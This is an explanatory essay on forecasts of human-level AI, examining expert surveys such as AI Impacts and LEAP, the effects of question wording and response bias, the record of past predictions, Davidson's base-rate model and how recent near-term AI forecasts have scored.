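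### Whether scaling is enough

In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Skeptics often cite this result as evidence that AGI is far away, but the question didn't mention a date. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling is enough, and a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 if it is. If scaling isn't enough, AGI needs new ideas, and the overall chance of AGI by 2040 is

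0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × p

where p is the chance that people find those ideas and build AGI with them by 2040. With p at 5%, the total is 22%. With p at 50%, it is 58%. Two people who agree completely about scaling can therefore have very different timelines.

Respondents may also have differed on what counted as current approaches. By early 2025, companies were already using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems, as well as making the models larger. One respondent might have counted that training as scaling and another as a new method. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers didn't think larger versions of the existing models would be enough, but only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

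### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same group of people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people whose predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world events, were unusually accurate. The eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

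The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so someone who held all the median views would have these probabilities:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The remaining 20% is the chance of no agreement before 2100. The overall chance is 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

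Few real panelists may hold this exact set of views, and multiplying medians can mislead. In a panel of three, for example, the first panelist might give a 95% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 60% chance that it comes by 2050. The second might give 80% and 20%, and the third 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 57%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Multiplying medians does work if the panelists who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same panelist is then in the middle on both questions. This seems likely to be roughly true, but the published medians don't show it.

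The superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a slightly earlier middle year of 2047. The two groups' agreement is mildly reassuring, because the superforecasters mostly don't work in AI and have less reason to exaggerate its importance. But both groups read much of the same news, so they could make the same mistakes.

### Predicting what panelists will say

The LEAP question is about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, because someone has to judge whether the forecast came true. This could produce a later date than a direct question would, since the institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and panelists might argue for years about the last few. They might also agree too early, if impressive demonstrations persuaded them before anyone had tested AI on less glamorous jobs.

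The definition also varies within the institute's summary. The main text compares AI with the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote refers to "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so someone using the footnote's standard should give a later date.

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. In an earlier round of LEAP, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The report first presented this as a 23% probability. But if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected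 the wording after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the problem. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

Surprisingly, LEAP's date for even odds is about ten years later than the HLMI date from 2023. LEAP's definition should be easier to meet, because it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. The reference to panelists' agreement may explain part of the difference. LEAP's published question also has no instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, and a separate question covers whether AGI will come at all, which may lead people to take more seriously the possibility that it won't.

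### A large impact without AGI

LEAP also asks how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

In the 2026 round, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. These add up to a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by then, although the experts' median answers imply only about a 20% chance that most panelists will agree by 2040 that AGI exists. Many of them evidently expect AI to change the world well before it can do everything that professionals do, so a late AGI date does not mean they expect little to happen in the meantime.

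Panelists had answered the same question about nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. These changes are modest, but all the 2026 answers came before AI's results in mathematics that autumn.

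### How the wording changes the answer

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is the largest known effect of wording in these surveys. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023, so it wasn't an accident of one sample. *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi's discussion of the 2023 results, puts them under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

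AI Impacts also asked about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two sets of answers should produce the same curve of probability over time, because each gives three points on it.

The two versions of the question produced very different curves. People who chose the years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while people who chose the probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. All the earlier surveys had shown the same tendency. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups of researchers whose answers differ by 17 years because the question was worded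 differently.

The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That is less than the 17-year effect of the wording, but the wording can't explain the change because both surveys used the same two versions. Surveys that repeat the same questions are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of the right date.

A third method projected a timeline from past progress instead of asking for a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If someone thought their area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the remaining four-fifths would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection from these answers was 19 years.

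This is fairly close to the direct HLMI answer of 24 years but very far from the 93 years for FAOL. It assumes a constant speed, while 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said the first. But people may judge the remaining distance poorly, since a field's last problems are often the hardest. The method also covers only one area of AI at a time, and human-level translation and human-level vision wouldn't by themselves amount to AGI.

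### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives only three points on a curve, so the analysts have to fill in the rest. Adamczewski describes two steps, fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and notes that both require judgment.

For the first step, AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and rise toward 100%. Within the range of the answers, the choice of family makes little difference. Beyond it, the choice can matter enormously. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. Two standard curves both fit these answers to within about one percentage point:

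| | 50% chance after | 90% chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance each year (a special case of the gamma) | 66 years | about 220 years |
| Log-normal | 73 years | about 530 years |

The researcher said nothing about the 22nd century or later, so the three-century difference in the last column comes entirely from the formula. Half of the HLMI respondents in 2023 answered this version of the question, in which the latest date was 2063, so their contribution to any figure for 2100 is extrapolated.

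Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so the fitted curve can't represent a respondent's belief that there is a 30% chance HLMI will never arrive. It would instead treat that 30% as a chance that HLMI arrives very late.

In the second step, AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, so a person who answers "in 10,000 years" contributes a number near zero for this century. In an average of dates, such as Müller and Bostrom's figure of 2081, that one answer can move the result by decades.

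The median probability for each year would be another reasonable choice, but it is less stable than the average when opinion splits into two camps, as it does for FAOL. Suppose 55 of 100 researchers think FAOL by 2100 is impossible and 45 think it is certain. The average probability is 45% and the median is zero. If six researchers switch from impossible to certain, the average rises to 51% but the median jumps to 100%.

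### Who replies

In 2023, AI Impacts sent a survey to 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, and 85% of them didn't answer. The lead researcher, Katja Grace, posted a summary online (Grace 2024, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*), and a commenter there argued that the low response rate probably biased the results. The commenter thought many AI researchers aren't very worried about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had.

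Grace defends her survey's 15% response rate in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers got 4%. So 15% is normal for this kind of survey, though the results could still be biased.

Her more important arguments are about the likely size of the bias:

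- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that it would ask about extinction.
- Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.
- Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.

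AI Impacts also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered payment to one random group of 1,003 researchers and none to another group of the same size. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. Paying people should bring in some who have no strong feelings about the subject.

These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers dominated the survey. Grace also found that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction as the whole group, 5%. But this check doesn't cover timelines. Someone who considers AGI a silly topic could guess from the phrase "the future of AI progress" that the survey would involve speculation about it, and delete the email. The people who replied may therefore expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do, even if they are no more worried about it.

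The differences AI Impacts could measure between researchers who replied and those who didn't don't all bias the results in the same direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and in 2023 those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as average. Seniority made little difference to answers about extinction, but that doesn't show whether it affects timelines.

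LEAP has a different problem, because the institute selects its panelists. Its results depend on which experts it chooses and on who is willing to keep answering long questionnaires. However, it gets more careful answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds, against about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. But Todd, who is a panelist himself, calls his own forecasts for LEAP "rushed".

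### Knowing AI and predicting it

Knowing what current systems can do and which problems have proved hard doesn't make AI researchers good at predicting what will happen decades from now, which also depends on money, politics and the pace of other research. Grace and colleagues point out that experts in many subjects have forecast poorly, and that, as far as they know, the researchers they surveyed have no special skill at forecasting. They take the large effects of question wording as further evidence of this, since a well-founded estimate shouldn't double when the question changes slightly.

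Averaging many answers reduces only the errors that vary randomly from person to person. If each of 1,714 researchers is wrong by about 30 years in a random direction, the error in their average shrinks to 30/√1714, or less than a year. But if they all make the same mistake, such as underestimating how much companies will spend, averaging doesn't reduce it. A large survey therefore gives a precise estimate of what researchers believe, which could still be far from the truth. The narrow error bands around the 2023 curve show only how precise that estimate is.

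Superforecasters have the opposite strengths. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of predictions about world events, so they weren't merely lucky. But most of those questions resolved within about a year, and nobody has a track record on questions about 2050.

Experts also have interests that could bias their answers. Someone at an AI company may own shares that would rise in value if people believed AGI was near. An academic may be reluctant to accept that companies with far larger budgets are about to solve the problem she has worked on all her life. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could happen without any dishonesty, since people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to choose a career in it.

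Researchers' expectations do seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical than researchers at the leading AI companies that automating AI research would set off explosive growth. The study is too small to show how common each view is, and it can't show why the two groups differ. Company researchers may be repeating their employers' hopes, or they may have seen stronger systems than the academics have.

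People may also judge their own work to be unusually hard to automate. When AI Impacts asked the FAOL group which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. The respondents were AI researchers, so many were naming jobs much like their own. They may be right, since they know those jobs best, but a surgeon or a plumber might have answered differently.

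Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and doesn't claim that they are reliable. She argues that people can't avoid relying on guesses, because anyone who decides to regulate AI or leave it alone is already assuming something about what it will do. Nobody has a well-tested mathematical model that could replace these guesses. That is a fair reason to run the surveys and publish the results, but a weaker reason to quote 2047 as if it were a measurement.

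### Disagreement and the chance of a long wait

Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 round of the LEAP survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. They disagreed this widely even though they had similar information and the question was about one well-defined achievement.

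AI researchers don't seem to realize how much they disagree with each other. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", while 44% answered "not much". Since individual forecasts ranged from a few years to centuries, many of those who thought their view was typical must have been wrong. So it doesn't help much to know that an expert feels confident of speaking for the field.

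The surveys give quite different answers about how much probability falls after 2100:

| Question | Probability after 2100 |
|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 survey | A little over 20% |
| FAOL, 2023 survey | More than 50% |
| AGI, LEAP 2026 | About 20%, including never |

The HLMI figure comes from Adamczewski's estimate of an 80% chance by 2110, and it depends partly on the shape of the fitted curves. LEAP's figure is better evidence because the institute asked about 2100 directly. Besides a long wait, its 20% covers worlds in which a catastrophe or a ban prevents AGI, and worlds in which AGI exists but most panelists refuse to call it that. It also covers an arrival in 2110, which is less than a century away. The median panelist must therefore put the chance that AGI takes several centuries well below 20%.

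The FAOL figure is the main survey evidence that human-level AI is a century or more away. It deserves some weight because 774 researchers answered the question after thinking about real occupations. But the HLMI group gave a much earlier date for nearly the same event, and none of the FAOL respondents had seen the AI systems of the following three years.

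## How past predictions have turned out

Nobody can check the surveys' main forecasts yet, because most of their dates are still in the future. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the early dates have passed. Those early forecasts varied more than skeptics suggest when they say, as they often do, that experts have always put AI about twenty years away. Skeptics conclude that today's forecasts deserve no more trust than the old ones, but most of the recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been too late rather than too early.

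### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a talk that there were already machines that think, learn and create. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes the four predictions he made for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

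In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Chess took about 40 years. The theorem took until at least 1996, when a program settled a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. Most theories in psychology still aren't computer programs.

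In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traces many early predictions to their original sources and places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before this had happened. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

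The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over scientific research would arrive in 1978. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his estimate of the time remaining grew from 16 years to 24.

Some of these researchers believed that a great chess program would capture the core of human intelligence. Some also expected to learn within a few years how people think. The researchers had no way to measure how much work remained.

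Some of the most famous quotations are misleading, however. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he said people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take between five and 500 years.

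The best evidence of what researchers in general believed is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Donald Michie reported the following year. They estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| More than 20 and up to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years, longer than in almost all surveys since, which mostly gave 30 to 40 years. The poll offered only a few options, so some people who chose 50 years may have meant 35. Even so, the respondents weren't predicting AI within twenty years.

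Their median date was 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, but few people would say that it had the intelligence of an adult. So about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic, and the other 42% haven't been proved wrong. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

In the early 1980s, enthusiasm for AI centered on expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders, and companies invested heavily in them. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term. The collapse of the expert-systems boom therefore showed that predictions about a product were wrong, and it is weak evidence about the reliability of forecasts of human-level AI.

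### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The claim that AI is always twenty years away gets much of its authority from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a collection of 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the stated year if someone gave a year for a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. He did not adjust dates for predictions about AI somewhat above or below human level, since there were about as many of each.

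This method involved a lot of judgment. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but taking the midpoint of the second person's range could put their predictions 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and were probably repeating old mistakes.

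They also found that the data did not support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with amateurs was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, but none for whether that person was an expert. One option in the column was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups.

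In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the criticism and noted that Katja Grace was able to find the error because the data were public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added a warning to the 2012 paper in 2017.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people actually did:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
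| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Predictions still cluster around twenty years away, but the cluster comes mostly from AGI researchers and futurists, who were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to give such a date. The samples are small, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

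AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added some that were missing, leaving 65 predictions. The few predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but those from before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far ahead. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public give dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answer a survey. Someone with an exciting forecast has more reason to publish it, so a collection of published forecasts makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

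Another problem with using failed predictions as evidence is that they can only be short forecasts, whatever experts in general believed. By 2012, a prediction from 1960 could have failed only if it gave AI 52 years or less. A 1960 prediction that AI would take two centuries was still untested, and a prediction that AI will never arrive can't be proved right.

Armstrong and Sotala had another reason for distrusting experts that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People tend to develop good judgment when they repeat a task and soon find out whether they were right, but people who predict AGI don't get that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress through steady work and money, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Insight is harder to predict. When they wrote, the Riemann hypothesis was still unproven and nobody could say how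 long a proof would take. It is even harder to predict when an insight will come if nobody has yet identified what it is.

### Seventy years without success

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Skeptics sometimes argue that if seventy years wasn't enough, another few decades probably won't be either. Davidson (2021) assessed the strength of this argument in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked when someone should expect AGI to arrive if they had been in isolation since 1956 and knew only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI.

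Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the Sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Before counting any real attempts, imagine one success and β failures. After *n* real failures, the chance of success next year is the imagined success divided by the number of attempts, real and imagined:

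1/(β + n + 1)

The chance of failing next year is therefore (β + n)/(β + n + 1). If that year fails too, the chance of failing in the year after is (β + n + 1)/(β + n + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of failing for *k* years in a row is (β + n)/(β + n + k), so the chance of succeeding at some point in those years is

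k/(β + n + k)

Researchers failed to build AGI in each of the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, so n = 70. Another 74 years remain until 2100, so k = 74. If β = 1, as in Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 74/145, or about 51%. If β = 299, it is 74/443, or about 17%.

The value of β depends on how hard AGI should have looked in 1956, because the chance of success in the first year is 1/(β + 1).

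| Chance in the first year | β | AGI by 2100 | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 51% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 30% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 17% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 6% | 3095 |

Davidson rejects the first row because it would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. It also gives different answers if each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, which makes no sense.

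He chose a lower figure by looking at comparable projects. In a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved, the median time to success was 75 years, but the list left out projects that failed. From this and three other comparisons, he settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He considered all four comparisons weak, and someone else could reasonably choose a figure several times higher or lower.

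Davidson also tried measuring effort by the number of researchers or by computing power instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so each coming year counted as more attempts. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he used researchers and to 15% when he used computing power. After combining the versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2100 were 5% and 35%.

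In the model, seventy years of failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. With β = 299, those seventy years reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Anyone who thinks the chance is far lower must have another reason, such as a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries.

In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson gave a surprising example in which someone who was more optimistic about AGI in 1956 should be far more pessimistic now. The years here are updated to 2026. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. That rule gave only a 1 in 71 chance of seventy failures in a row, so after seventy failures this person should be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible and give it less than a 3% chance by 2100. Someone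 who started with the same 20% but a lower first-year chance of 1 in 100 would be much less surprised by the failures and should now give AGI about a 21% chance by 2100.

### What the base rate leaves out

Davidson's model counts each year as either a success or a failure, so a year in which AI learned to write working software is a failure, just like a year with no progress. The model would give a 17% chance of human-level AI by 2100 whether the best AI in 2026 could prove new theorems or only play checkers.

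He left out partial progress on purpose. He wanted a base rate, a starting estimate based on how often comparable projects succeed, which people could then adjust using everything else they know. In 2021 he thought the model's near-term figures were too high because AI was still far from human level. Five years of fast progress is a reason to raise them.

The size of the adjustment depends on how strong the progress is as evidence for an early date. A 17% chance means odds of about 1 to 5. Suppose that AI as capable as today's is ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2100 as in one where it doesn't. The odds then become 10 to 5, a chance of about 67%. With a factor of two, they become 2 to 5, or about 29%. The model can't be used to determine which factor is right, so it is a mistake to quote 17% or 51% as a forecast.

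### Forecasts that people have scored

Since 2021, researchers have collected forecasts about AI that can be checked within a few years. The first big surprise was in mathematics. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's best score on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters predicted that it would reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

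In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on the 38 questions that came due by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

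One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at about 2%, and the experts at about 9%.

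The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, LEAP, has made similar mistakes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late-2025 survey that asked for forecasts of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

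Forecasters also underestimated AI on tests where the result doesn't depend on a handful of problems. One is FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. As a LEAP panelist, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel also predicted AI's 80% time horizon, which the research organization METR defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most panelists expected three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked about right in October.

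### A group that did better

Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people answered a public survey run by the website AI Digest about what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Most had heard of it through social media or the site's newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

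| | Before | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks (1 = human experts' standard) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
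| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than LEAP's. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while most LEAP panelists, who answered later, expected a lower score even at the end of 2026. The group still underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was outdated. The companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple over the next year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

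The forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry. Epoch AI suggests that they predicted test scores well partly because they could extrapolate from many past scores, but they had much less data about AI's effects on the world.

### AI 2027 and Rodney Brooks

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 80%, an event predicted for two years after publication would arrive six months late. This makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although many readers thought it extreme when it came out in April 2025. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

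The figure of 70 to 90% comes from the scenario's own writers, who had to decide how to weigh many different kinds of event. The predictions whose dates have passed are also the less dramatic ones. In the scenario, capable software agents lead to superintelligence because AI enormously speeds up AI research, and most of that speedup was still to come in late 2026.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, keeps the best-known record of skeptical predictions. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions with dates attached about driverless cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and he promised to score them every January until 2050. For some, he gave the earliest year he expected something to happen. For example, he expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and no robot that understands people as a six-year-old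 does within his lifetime.

Brooks was right that companies were promising driverless cars far too soon, and he has since said that some of his own predictions were too optimistic. His record is good evidence that new machines take longer to spread through the physical world than their makers expect. It is less informative about AGI. A prediction of "no earlier than 2048" cannot fail a yearly check until the event happens, so we would see the same long run of successes even if AGI were going to arrive suddenly in 2035. His predictions are also mostly about robots and vehicles, while the forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress were mostly about mathematics and software.

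### Who was too slow

In October 2026, Todd compared how well different groups had predicted AI's progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. When they promised a result in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

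Todd includes himself among those who underestimated the pace of AI progress. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He later gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

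Todd identifies two mistakes in his early forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that future progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low test scores. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and if it keeps doubling, it will reach 8% and then 16%. Someone who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect 6% and then 8%.

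Forecasts about the economy were much more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that no large effect had appeared. More demanding forecasts can't be checked yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predict that American GDP and labor force participation will stay close to their historical trends until 2030, even though they expect AI to become far more capable by then.

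### Whether short-range scores show who is right about AGI

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did very slightly better, by an amount that could easily be chance. The survey is the best test so far of whether people who expect AGI soon have predicted the last few years better than everyone else, and its results give us little reason to trust their dates more than other people's.

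Epoch AI explains that someone may expect a long wait for AGI because they think test scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores are weak evidence that AGI is close. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about the second point. They can predict the same scores for next year and still be many years apart on AGI, so those scores won't settle their argument.

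AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the group was about right on the tests and that its median date for HLMI was 2030, so a naive reading would be that HLMI is on track for 2030. This reading is naive because the half who expected HLMI after 2030 were just as accurate, and the same reasoning would support their dates too.

The economic forecasts don't show which side is right either. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 can also expect GDP to look normal in 2026, because companies take time to change how they work.

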